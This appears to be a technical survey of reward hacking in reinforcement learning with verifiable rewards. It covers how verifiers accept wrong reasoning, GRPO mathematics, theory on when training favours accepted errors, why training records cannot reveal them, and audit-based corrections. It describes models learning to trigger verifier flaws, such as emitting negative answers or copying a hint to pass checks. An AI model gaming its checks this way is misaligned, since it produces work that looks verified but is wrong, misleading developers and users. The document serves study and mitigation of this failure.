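# When a verifier accepts wrong reasoning steps: reward hacking in the reinforcement learning of chain-of-thought

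## How a verifier comes to reward wrong reasoning

Developers teach large language models to reason partly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model writes many attempted solutions to a problem with a known answer, a program called the verifier checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to write solutions like those that passed. Verifiers sometimes pass solutions that are wrong or contain a wrong step, and training then reinforces those mistakes just as it would reinforce sound reasoning.

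The solutions are chains of thought. A language model can answer a word problem with just a number, or it can write out its working first, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likens to a pupil having to show how she arrived at an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) described a chain of thought as a coherent series of intermediate reasoning steps that lead to the final answer. That paper elicited these chains by putting a few worked examples in the prompt, whereas RLVR trains the model to write them by default.

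The term RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how a family of open models was trained. In each round, the developer typically draws a question from a set with known answers. The model being trained, called the policy when viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, produces several responses. The verifier assigns each response a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters. According to *ReSyn* (2026), this makes rewarded solutions more likely and the others less likely. A penalty term usually keeps the policy from drifting far from a reference copy of the model.

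This loop checks the reasoning only if someone builds a verifier to do so. The Chinese company DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made the method popular, did not check it. In the paper's first experiment, the model earned rewards only for getting the final answer right and for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places.

Many developers make the adjustment with an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A reward of 1 carries little information by itself, since on an easy question every attempt may earn it. GRPO therefore scores each response against the other responses to the same question. The resulting number, the advantage, sets how hard training pushes the probability of that response up or down:

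advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. If the verifier accepts 4 of them, the mean reward is 0.25, each accepted response gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each rejected one gets about −0.6. If it accepts only one, that response gets just under +4. If it accepts all or none, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

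When the reward depends on the outcome alone, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response the same advantage. A false step in an accepted response therefore gets the same +1.7 as the sound steps around it. GRPO also calculates the advantage only from the verifier's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including mistakes.

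### What verifiers check

An outcome verifier checks only the final answer or, for code, how the finished program behaves. In mathematics, it usually extracts the answer from the response, standardizes the notation and compares the result with a reference answer. It may compare them as text, as numbers within some tolerance, or as algebraic expressions, and each method can produce errors. For example, a strict text comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers, and a loose numerical tolerance accepts wrong answers that are close to the reference.

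For programming problems, the verifier runs the program on a set of test cases. A program that fails only on inputs outside that set will pass.

When no mechanical test is available, developers can use another language model as a judge. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides learned checkers into discriminative models, which return only a score, and generative models, which write a critique and derive the score from it. A judge can recognise that two differently worded answers agree, but its verdict may depend on wording in ways that nobody intended.

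A step verifier scores the intermediate steps as well, and a learned one is called a process reward model. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built one at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They had people label each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, then trained a model to predict whether a step was correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct, so ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%.

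A general-purpose model can also grade reasoning steps from written instructions. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge to mark each paragraph of a solution 1 or 0 and to mark the final answer separately.

The meaning of a step's mark is not fully settled. Liu and colleagues distinguish labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from labels that record how much it is likely to contribute to a right answer. With the second kind of label, a false step that the model can easily correct later may earn a good mark even when the verifier is working correctly.

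### Three accepted errors in one sum

A school buys 12 boxes of 15 pencils and gives away 60 pencils. How many are left? A sound solution has two steps: 12 × 15 = 180, and 180 − 60 = 120.

Suppose a response calculates 12 × 15 = 170, then 170 − 60 = 120. Both steps are false, but the errors cancel and the answer is right. An outcome verifier accepts the response because it compares only the final answer, 120, with the reference.

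Whether the verifier was wrong to accept this solution depends on the goal. Gupta and Joshi note that the intended reward is usually the correctness of the final answer, and by that standard the acceptance was right. If the developer wants valid reasoning, it was an error. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) applies the strictest form of this second standard, under which a solution is correct if and only if every step is. The cancelled slips do no harm this time to someone who needs only a pencil count, but they matter a good deal to someone who means to rely on the working or hopes the model will use it again on the next order.

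Another response computes 12 × 15 = 170, and then 170 − 60 = 110. The step verifier gives the incorrect multiplication a high score. If its task is to judge whether steps are correct, that score is an error whether or not the final answer is correct.

The subtraction is harder to classify because it is done correctly but uses a wrong number. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* uses a prompt that defines a paragraph as wrong if it relies on an earlier wrong paragraph. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by supervising their model only up to the first incorrect step.

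**The verifier accepts a wrong final answer.** A third response gives 119 as its final answer, and the verifier gives it a reward of 1 because it tolerates a relative error of 1%. This is clearly a mistake, unless the school wanted only an approximate count.

Papers use "false positive" for different cases. Lightman and colleagues use it for a solution like the one whose slips cancelled out. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any incorrect solution that the verifier accepts, and in its arithmetic tasks correctness depends on the final answer, as in the example with 119. A false-positive rate from one line of work may therefore include cases that the other excludes.

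### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Even when people agree on what "wrong" means, they can use different measures of how often a verifier wrongly accepts a response. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are correct. A verifier that accepts all 100 correct responses and 5% of the 900 wrong ones (45) accepts 145 in total, or 14.5%.

- The **spurious-acceptance rate**, written ρ, is the chance that the verifier accepts, given that the response is wrong. Here it is 45 out of 900, or 5%. For whole responses, the literature on noisy verifiers calls this the false-positive rate. The same quantity exists for single steps.
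- The **accepted-error share** is the chance that a response is wrong, given that the verifier accepted it. Here it is 45 out of 145, or about 31%.
- The **joint rate** is the chance that a response is both wrong and accepted. Here it is 45 out of 1,000, or 4.5%.

The false-negative rate, which is the chance that the verifier rejects a correct response, is zero in this example. If p is the proportion of responses that are correct, and the verifier rejects none of those, then

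accepted-error share = ρ(1 − p) ÷ [p + ρ(1 − p)]

The share moves a great deal with p, even when the verifier stays the same. With ρ held at 5%:

| Responses that are correct | Wrong and accepted | All accepted | Accepted-error share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95% | 5.95% | 83% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 14.5% | 31% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 90.5% | 0.6% |

The same effect occurs in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can be false even when the test is good. We can therefore infer little from a ρ of 5% alone about the quality of the responses that training will reinforce. Few of the accepted responses are wrong on questions that the policy nearly always gets right, but wrong responses can outnumber correct ones on questions it rarely solves.

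GRPO makes the problem worse on questions that the policy cannot solve at all. If all 16 responses in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier rejects every one, the advantages are all zero, and the group contributes no policy gradient. If instead each wrong response has an independent 5% chance of being accepted, the verifier will accept at least one in about 56% of these groups. When it accepts exactly one, that response gets an advantage of just under +4, the largest possible in a group of 16.

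### Errors that a policy can learn to produce

The combined effect of such pushes depends on whether the accepted errors have anything in common. Egashira and colleagues call a verifier error random if, given the correct verdict, it does not depend on the question or the response. Researchers usually model random errors by flipping the reward with a fixed probability. A patterned error, which Egashira and colleagues call "systematic", depends on the question and the content of the response. For example, the verifier might accept any answer close to the correct one, or any response containing a certain keyword.

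In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a faulty mathematics verifier that accepts both the correct answer and any negative number. If 5% of the wrong responses to the pencil problem are negative before training, this verifier starts with a ρ of 5%, the same as a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong responses at random.

The two start to behave differently once training begins. With the lottery, nothing the policy writes can raise a wrong response's chance of acceptance above 5%, so ρ stays the same. With the faulty verifier, a minus sign raises that chance from zero to certainty. Each negative answer that the policy happens to sample earns a reward and becomes more likely, so ρ can climb far above 5% even though the verifier hasn't changed. Egashira and colleagues include this in the distinction: error rates stay constant under random noise, but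 they can change under systematic error because the model may learn to trigger or avoid the error. For example, if the verifier wrongly rejects a certain format, the policy can stop using that format.

The policy can exploit only some of the verifier's recurring mistakes. For example, a misprint in the answer key produces the same wrong verdict every time its question comes up, but the policy does not choose its questions. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive "exploitable" only if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

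Developers can look for patterns in a verifier's errors before training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), which argues that the shape of an error matters as well as its size, describes a test that needs no human judge. The developer changes an answer's meaning and checks whether the verifier still accepts it. If it does, the verifier has certainly produced a false positive.

Learning to trigger a verifier's mistakes is a special case of reward hacking, an older problem in reinforcement learning. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as its first formal definition. They distinguish a true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which training optimises. In RLVR the proxy is the verifier's verdict. The pair is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward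 while lowering the expected true reward.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms. The true values are 1 and 2, so the proxy reverses their order. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, although the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

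That reassuring case relies on a robot that picks its rooms without randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may act randomly, as a language model does when it samples responses, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. In this sense practically every imperfect verifier is hackable. But a verifier counts as hackable if some change of policy would raise its reward and lower the true reward, even if training never makes that change.

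Reward hacking occurs in training when the reward from the verifier rises while performance on the intended task falls. Accepting a single error, or even errors at a low, steady rate, does not by itself amount to reward hacking.

Papers disagree somewhat about how far performance must fall, and from what baseline, to count as reward hacking. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one from 2022. Suppose a policy's real accuracy climbs from 10% to 40% and then falls to 25%, while the verifier's reward keeps rising. The fall is reward hacking if measured from the policy's earlier peak, but not if the untrained model is the base policy, because accuracy is still above that model's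 10%.

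## Theory: when training favours correct responses and when it favours accepted errors

Two theoretical papers reach different conclusions about when training on an imperfect verifier raises accuracy and when it lowers it, largely because they assume different kinds of error. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), whose main result concerns random errors, concludes that verifier errors mostly slow learning down. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies errors that follow a pattern and shows that the verifier's reward can keep rising while accuracy collapses.

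### The index J

Rad and colleagues look at one question at a time and treat each complete response as a single choice. They group the possible responses into "modes", such as recurring ways of solving the problem, and label each mode correct or wrong. The verifier accepts correct responses at one rate and wrong responses at another, and the index J is the difference:

J = acceptance rate of correct responses − acceptance rate of wrong responses

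Equivalently, J is 1 minus the false-negative rate minus the false-positive rate. Statisticians call it Youden's index, after the author who proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A perfect verifier has a J of 1. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones has a J of 0.7. A verifier that accepts half of the correct responses and half of the wrong ones has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones.

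J matters because GRPO normalises the rewards of correct and wrong responses with the same group mean and standard deviation, σ. With enough samples, the average advantage of correct responses therefore exceeds that of wrong ones by J ÷ σ.

Write w for the probability that the policy gives a wrong response, and η for the learning rate. With one correct mode and one wrong mode, Rad and colleagues derive this equation:

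rate of change of w = −η × (J ÷ σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Additional modes introduce another factor, which is always positive, so the sign of J alone determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, w shrinks towards zero and the policy ends up always correct. If J is zero, training has no systematic effect. If J is negative, w grows towards 1, and more training makes the policy worse.

The equation also implies that learning is slow on questions that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. With a perfect verifier, w falls about 127 times as fast when it is at 50% as when it is at 99%, and at 100% it doesn't fall at all.

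The paper's title refers to its main claim, that noise in the verifier changes the rate of learning but not its fate. As long as J stays positive, the policy ends up the same as it would with a perfect verifier. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a J of 1.

This claim applies to training without a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The paper also analyses training with such a penalty, in which case w settles between zero and its value in the reference model. Where it settles depends on J, and under a strong penalty the improvement over the reference model is roughly proportional to J ÷ σ. A noisier verifier then leaves the policy less accurate, however long training lasts.

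### Experiments with random errors in code rewards

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, sampled eight responses per problem and ran GRPO for 1,410 steps without a penalty. To produce each value of J, they randomly flipped verdicts from a test suite, and they repeated each setting five times. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

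| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results support the predicted boundary at J = 0. Accuracy rose in every run with a positive J, barely changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was just below zero. The collapse may be partly a side effect of the software, which gave zero reward to responses over the length limit. As Rad and colleagues note, a failing model may write longer responses, and the extra rejections would lower the effective J further.

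After two passes through the data, noisy and clean training had produced policies with different accuracies, so the experiment doesn't establish that the two would eventually reach the same accuracy. The authors say they are agnostic about what the final accuracies would have been.

Rad and colleagues also report that false positives are often more damaging than false negatives at the same J. Their evidence is the two settings with a J of 0.3, where accuracy differed by 1.4 percentage points. They cite their late-stage formulas in support, but those formulas imply the opposite, that errors die out faster when the verifier has no false negatives.

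The equation above explains the result better because these policies were far from the late stage. At 12.8% accuracy, J ÷ σ is about 1.6 for the verifier with only false negatives and about 0.7 for the verifier with only false positives, so the policy trained with the first should start learning about 2.3 times as fast. This check is rough because accuracy varies between problems and groups of eight are small. It suggests that the ranking depends on the policy's current accuracy, so it may not hold for a policy that solves most problems.

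### When the reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues assume that the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same response and accepts every correct response. The possible responses then fall into three groups: correct responses, which the policy gives with probability p, as before; accepted errors, with probability h; and rejected responses, with probability n. The verifier's average reward is the acceptance probability a = p + h, and the accepted-error share is q = h ÷ a.

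They model training as gradient flow, in which the policy moves in infinitely small steps in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Acceptance can never fall along this path. But a correct response and an accepted error add equally to acceptance, so the objective does not favour either.

Correctness can be written as p = a(1 − q), and its rate of change has two parts:

rate of change of p = (1 − q) × (rate of change of a) − a × (rate of change of q)

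Training increases correctness because the verifier accepts more responses, and reduces it because a larger share of those responses is wrong. Moya and colleagues prove that the reward rises while correctness falls somewhere along the training path if and only if the loss exceeds the gain at some moment.

Suppose the verifier accepts 50% of responses and the accepted-error share is 20%, so the policy is correct 40% of the time. If acceptance rises by one percentage point, that adds about 0.8 points of correctness. A one-point rise in the accepted-error share at the same time removes about 0.5 points, so correctness still improves. A two-point rise removes about 1.0 points, so correctness falls. A growing accepted-error share is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself mean that the policy is getting worse.

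### A worked case: the same false-positive rate with two different endings

A positive J guarantees success in one paper but does not prevent accepted errors in the other. To explain the difference, the following calculation, which is original to this report, compares random and patterned errors that start at the same rate.

Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are correct, 5% are accepted errors and the verifier rejects the other 75%. The verifier accepts 5 of every 80 wrong responses, so its false-positive rate is 6.25% and J is about 0.94. Assume that the policy is unrestricted, meaning that training can change the probability of each response independently. Assume also that training follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far the policy's probabilities move. Each response then grows or shrinks in proportion to how far its expected reward lies above or below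 the average:

rate of change of a response's probability = its probability × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If the errors are patterned, correct responses and accepted errors both earn a reward of 1 every time. Both become more common at the same proportional rate, so there are always four correct responses for each accepted error. Training stops when no rejected responses remain.

| Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | False-positive rate | J |
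|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 75% | 6.25% | 0.94 |
| 40% | 10% | 50% | 17% | 0.83 |
| 72% | 18% | 10% | 64% | 0.36 |
| 79.2% | 19.8% | 1% | 95% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

If the errors are random, every wrong response has the same 6.25% chance of being accepted. A correct response earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.0625 on average, so wrong responses become rarer during training until 100% of responses are correct. The verifier accepts every response at the end of both runs, but one in five is wrong in the run with patterned errors.

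Under these assumptions, correctness in both cases changes at the rate p × w × J, where J is the index at that moment. J stays at 0.94 until w reaches zero if the errors are random, but falls to zero if they are patterned, so learning stops while 20% of the responses are still wrong.

Rad and colleagues allow the verifier's error rates to change over time, and say that their equation gives the direction of learning at each moment. However, their derivation assumes that the verifier accepts all wrong modes at the same rate, which is not true when errors are patterned. They also advise developers to estimate J early in training. In the patterned case, an early estimate would be 0.94, which is close to perfect but does not predict how training will end.

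The ratio of correct responses to accepted errors can also stay at four to one without the natural gradient. Suppose training finds the policy that maximises acceptance minus a penalty for Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. That policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends only on the response's reward, then rescales all the probabilities equally. Correct responses and accepted errors have the same reward, so their ratio doesn't change.

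The calculation also applies to invalid reasoning if "correct" means that every step is valid. In the pencil problem, an outcome verifier always accepts the response whose two slips cancel out, so on that question alone, sound working earns no more reward than the lucky slips. But the policy uses the same parameters for other questions, where a careless multiplication usually leads to a wrong answer. This is the intuition behind a theorem that outcome rewards favour valid chains.

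### What gives accepted errors an advantage

Correctness never falls in the worked case, because J cannot be negative when the verifier accepts every correct response, and so neither can p × w × J. With such a verifier, correctness can fall only if something favours accepted errors over correct responses that earn the same reward. Shared parameters can do this, because an update that makes one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. Finite sampling can do it by chance. The ordinary gradient, which measures a step by how far it moves the model's parameters, can do it even when each response has its own parameter.

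Moya and colleagues derive a formula for whether accepted errors gain on correct responses under the ordinary gradient. For each group, they take the direction in parameter space that raises the logarithm of the group's probability fastest. Call these directions s_G for correct responses, s_H for accepted errors and s_N for rejected responses. Then

growth rate of log(h ÷ p) = a(1 − a) × [(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖²]

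The accepted-error share grows exactly when the bracket is positive.

The first term in the bracket, which they call "correctness-to-hack leakage", compares the change that favours correct responses over rejected ones with the change that favours accepted errors over correct responses. The term is positive if the two changes point in broadly the same direction. Suppose correct solutions are laid out more neatly than rejected ones, and accepted errors are neater still because a lenient judge accepts them for their neatness. Training then makes the policy neater, which favours accepted errors over correct solutions. If accepted errors are messier than correct solutions, the same training disfavours them and the term is negative.

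The second term, "hack bias", arises because accepted errors contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted responses. It is never negative. If the directions stay fixed, a larger share of accepted errors pushes training more strongly towards such errors. But the directions change during training, so this feedback may not continue.

The simplest case has one response in each group, each with its own adjustable score. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is 2q, so accepted errors gain on correct responses only when they make up more than half of the accepted responses. In the worked case they make up 20%, so the ordinary gradient would favour the correct responses. Under the natural gradient the two terms cancel exactly, which is why the ratio stayed fixed.

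However, the outcome may depend on how common each mode is, rather than on the total share of correct responses. Rad and colleagues show that GRPO has a "winner-take-all" tendency among correct modes, in which the mode with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. Patterned errors earn the same reward as correct responses, so the same mathematics should apply to every mode that the verifier accepts. Suppose that in the worked case, the 20% of responses that are correct use ten methods at 2% each, and the 5% that are accepted errors all use one trick. The trick is then the most common accepted mode, so by this extension of their result it would eventually displace the correct methods, and correctness would fall to zero.

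Moya and colleagues checked their formula in contextual bandits, simple simulations where the policy makes one choice per question. The simulation had eight questions, with 16 possible responses per group for each question, and a policy with four shared parameters. Acceptance started at two-thirds. In the main setting, leakage started at −1 and hack bias at four times the accepted-error share.

- **Starting share of 10%:** the bracket began at −0.6. Acceptance and correctness both rose.
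- **Starting share of 30%:** the bracket began at +0.2. Correctness rose at first and then fell while acceptance kept rising.
- **Starting share of 50%:** the bracket began at +1. Correctness fell throughout.

They then kept the share at 30% and changed only the features of the rejected responses. When this made leakage positive, correctness began to fall soon after training started. When it made leakage strongly negative, correctness rose throughout. A developer therefore cannot use the verifier's false-positive rate and the starting share alone to predict whether correctness will fall, because the outcome also depends on how the model represents the wrong answers that the verifier catches. A small neural network that learned its own representation showed the same dependence on the starting share.

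Chance also affects training, because each group contains a limited number of responses. On a hard question, the only accepted response may be an error in one group and correct in another, and GRPO reinforces both equally. Rad and colleagues compare these fluctuations to genetic drift and show that they shrink with the square root of the group size. The fluctuations don't favour errors on average, but they can push an individual run towards errors when correct responses are rare.

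### Small differences in reward and the "policy cliff"

We have assumed so far that accepted errors and correct responses earn exactly the same reward. In practice, developers often add small bonuses or penalties, for length or format, for example, and a learned judge may score equally good answers slightly differently. Xu (2025) argues in *The Policy Cliff* that such small differences in reward can change a model's behaviour abruptly.

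If no reward changes by more than ε, the value of the best action changes by at most ε ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to future rewards. This value therefore changes smoothly with the rewards, but which action is best can change abruptly. For example, if two lines of reasoning are worth 1.000 and 0.999, raising the second by 0.002 makes a policy that always picks the best one switch completely.

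Xu uses this to explain why a model rewarded only for final answers may reach them by a shortcut and then write a false justification. The reward doesn't favour the sound derivation, so a slight advantage for the shortcut can be enough to make the model take it. A developer can also use small tie-breaking rewards to steer the model towards the desired behaviour when the main reward doesn't distinguish it from the alternatives.

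The argument concerns the best policy under a given reward, which training may take a very long time to reach. If accepted errors in the worked case earn a bonus of 0.001, training under the natural gradient takes about 6 units of time to cut rejected responses to one for every hundred correct ones, but about 1,390 units to make accepted errors as common as correct responses. In a run of ordinary length, the bonus would hardly matter, and the sharp change the argument predicts would look very gradual.

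GRPO makes the policy cliff much steeper because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose the verifier accepts all 16 responses in a group, and 3 of them are errors with the 0.001 bonus. The standard deviation is tiny, so each error gets an advantage of about +2.1 and each correct response about −0.5. GRPO would assign the same advantages if the errors had earned 1 and the correct responses 0. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which weakens the effect somewhat. The policy cliff is a realistic concern for GRPO once a policy passes nearly every check and only the minor rewards still vary.

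Xu reports a proof that entropy regularization, which rewards the policy for staying random, makes the policy change smoothly again as the reward changes, though the policy then no longer always picks the best action. A KL penalty has a similar smoothing effect. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the 0.001 bonus raises the odds of an accepted error against a correct response by only about 11%. But the penalty also keeps the policy close to the reference model's ratio of the two, which in the worked case still leaves one accepted error for every four correct responses.

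### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues prove that a developer cannot, in general, detect accepted errors by monitoring training, even with a record of every question, response, verdict, gradient and version of the policy. The record lacks only independent information about which responses are correct.

Two hypothetical worlds have the same verifier and initial model, but every accepted response is correct in the first world and some are wrong in the second. Training uses only the verdicts, which are the same in both worlds. With the same random draws, the policy samples the same responses and receives the same rewards and updates, so the training records are identical. An alarm that depends only on the record must therefore go off in both worlds or in neither. Its detection rate in the second world equals its false-alarm rate in the first, and recording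 more of the same data doesn't help.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong isn't enough to identify them. Swapping the correct and wrong labels on the accepted responses leaves the record unchanged, so a monitor makes the same prediction about a given response under both labellings, and that prediction is wrong under one of them. For any monitor and any accepted response, at least one labelling consistent with the record therefore makes the monitor err on that response at least half the time.

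Moya and colleagues also conclude from the swap that no method relying on the record alone can guarantee a remedy under every labelling. A remedy should make accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. If an adjustment does this under one labelling, then under the other it makes correct responses less likely without making accepted errors less likely.

The usual penalty for moving away from a reference model limits how much the probability of accepted errors can change. For example, if the KL divergence from the reference is 0.02, that probability can differ from the reference model's by at most 10 percentage points. But the limit applies to decreases as well as increases, and the penalty may pull the policy back toward the reference model after it has improved.

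These results are weaker in practice than they may sound, because the proofs treat every labelling of the accepted responses as possible, including one in which 12 × 15 = 170 is correct and 12 × 15 = 180 is wrong. A reader who can multiply can rule out that labelling. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can remove the obstacle and that a monitor may succeed on a particular task. A monitor that reads chains of thought for suspicious reasoning may therefore work, but only if its designer has given it some knowledge or assumption about what correct work looks like.

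### How audits restore control

Moya and colleagues use audits to determine whether accepted responses are correct. Their method estimates which change to the model would make the audited errors more likely, then changes the model in the opposite direction.

This push can also suppress correct responses, because they share parameters with the accepted errors. A method called projected audit correction therefore removes the part of the correction that would change how fast acceptance grows. Acceptance is the sum of correct responses and accepted errors, so the remaining correction adds to the correct responses whatever it takes from the accepted errors.

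Their main theorem states when it works. If λ is the strength of the correction, accepted errors decline and correct responses increase whenever

λ‖P∇h‖² > ∇h·∇a

Here ∇h and ∇a are the gradients of the accepted-error and acceptance probabilities, and P removes the part of a gradient that lies along ∇a. The left side is the correction's push against errors, and the right side is the push towards errors from the verifier's reward. The theorem also gives a limit on the accepted-error share after training for time t:

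q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) × q(0) + [D ÷ (4λκ)] × (1 − e^(−λκt))

The pressure towards errors is at most D, and κ measures how effective the correction remains during training. If λκ is 1 and D is 0.4, the limit approaches 10%. If there is no pressure towards errors, the limit falls to zero.

The guarantee assumes that the audits are accurate and cover every accepted error that the policy might produce. A developer with such complete audits could more simply subtract the full error gradient with λ = 1. This is the same as training on a perfect verifier, because acceptance minus accepted errors is correctness. The practical question is how well the method works with fewer audits.

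Moya and colleagues first applied the correction in their bandits with λ = 6, starting with one-third of responses in each group. When they audited every response, the projected correction raised correctness and reduced accepted errors throughout. The version without projection initially reduced both correctness and accepted errors. They then audited only a fixed selection of responses. Accepted errors remained common when the selection was small, and auditing more responses lowered the final error rate.

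Next they trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, on a digit puzzle. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits, and the verifier checked only the last pair. Every question included a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced an accepted error. The authors first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct, hint-copying and rejected answers. They then ran GRPO for 20 rounds, with 320 sampled responses in total, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The average results on test questions were:

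| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO alone | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, one quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Correction without projection, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Correction without projection, one quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

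With GRPO alone, the verifier's score became nearly perfect, but the model lost its ability to do the task. Accuracy fell in all five runs, and a second starting mixture gave a similar result. However, the conditions strongly favoured the errors, because the hint made them easy to produce, the authors had trained the model to copy the hint, and accepted errors outnumbered correct responses before GRPO began. We can't tell from this experiment how often reward hacking would appear if the starting conditions were less favourable to errors.

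The audits reversed the outcome with few labels. Auditing one quarter of accepted responses took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for full auditing, and final accuracy was two points lower. Projection made learning faster. With full auditing, accuracy on a separate set of questions reached 85.0% after five rounds, compared with 65.6% without projection. By the end of training, the simpler correction without projection was at least as accurate.

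The authors audited a random quarter of the accepted responses, so every accepted error had a chance of being caught. They weighted each error they found by the inverse of its known audit probability, so one error found at a 25% audit rate counted as four. This correction is right on average, although small samples make it noisy. It isn't guaranteed to be right on average for a kind of error that auditors never check or consistently mistake for correct work.

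## Experiments that add errors to the reward on purpose

Researchers can test these theories by flipping a trusted verifier's verdicts at a known rate or by a known rule, training a model on the corrupted rewards, and measuring the model's true accuracy with the original verifier. The coding experiment by Rad and colleagues followed this design.

The results range from almost no loss of accuracy to total collapse. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often the verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it.

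### Random errors

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the open model Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, each group of responses to a question had a fixed chance of having all its test results flipped between pass and fail.

The model scored 0.487 on 90 validation problems before training and 0.890 after training on clean rewards. Corrupting between 5% and 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point. The loss was 1.4 points at 25%, 2.0 points at 30%, and much larger from 40% upwards. These estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8 points.

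These figures come from the paper's revised version. Gupta and Joshi give different figures for the same study. They report that the best score stays within 2 points of the clean run at error rates of up to 15%.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper than the Summit* (2025), Lv and colleagues found a similar tolerance for reward errors in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, Lv's team flipped the rewards for 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. When the team flipped the rewards for half of the questions, the model learned nothing.

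Training can survive so many errors because flipping a whole group simply reverses every advantage in it. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

average advantage = (1 − 2p) × clean advantage

When p is 30%, seven groups in ten push the policy in the right direction and three push it in the opposite direction, so the average push is still in the right direction, at 40% of its original strength. When p is 50%, the pushes cancel out on average.

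Flipping verdicts on single responses does more damage than flipping them for whole groups at the same rate. Suppose one response in a group of 16 is correct and the verifier either passes or fails each response. With clean verdicts, the correct response gets an advantage of +3.9. If all the verdicts flip in 10% of groups, its average advantage is still +3.1. But if each verdict has its own 10% chance of flipping, the verifier passes an average of 1.5 wrong responses per group. Those responses usually get positive advantages too, and the correct response's average advantage falls to +2.3.

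Plesner and colleagues compared four kinds of error at a rate of 10%, using Qwen3 8B and another open model, GLM4 9B. The best validation scores were:

| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a question | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for all responses to a question | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All test results for one response | 0.864 | 0.866 |
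| Each test result separately | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Most of the noisy settings had only one or two training runs, so the small differences may be due to chance. Still, both models did worse when errors changed the ranking of responses within a group. A 10% error rate can therefore affect training quite differently in two papers, depending on whether the errors change that ranking.

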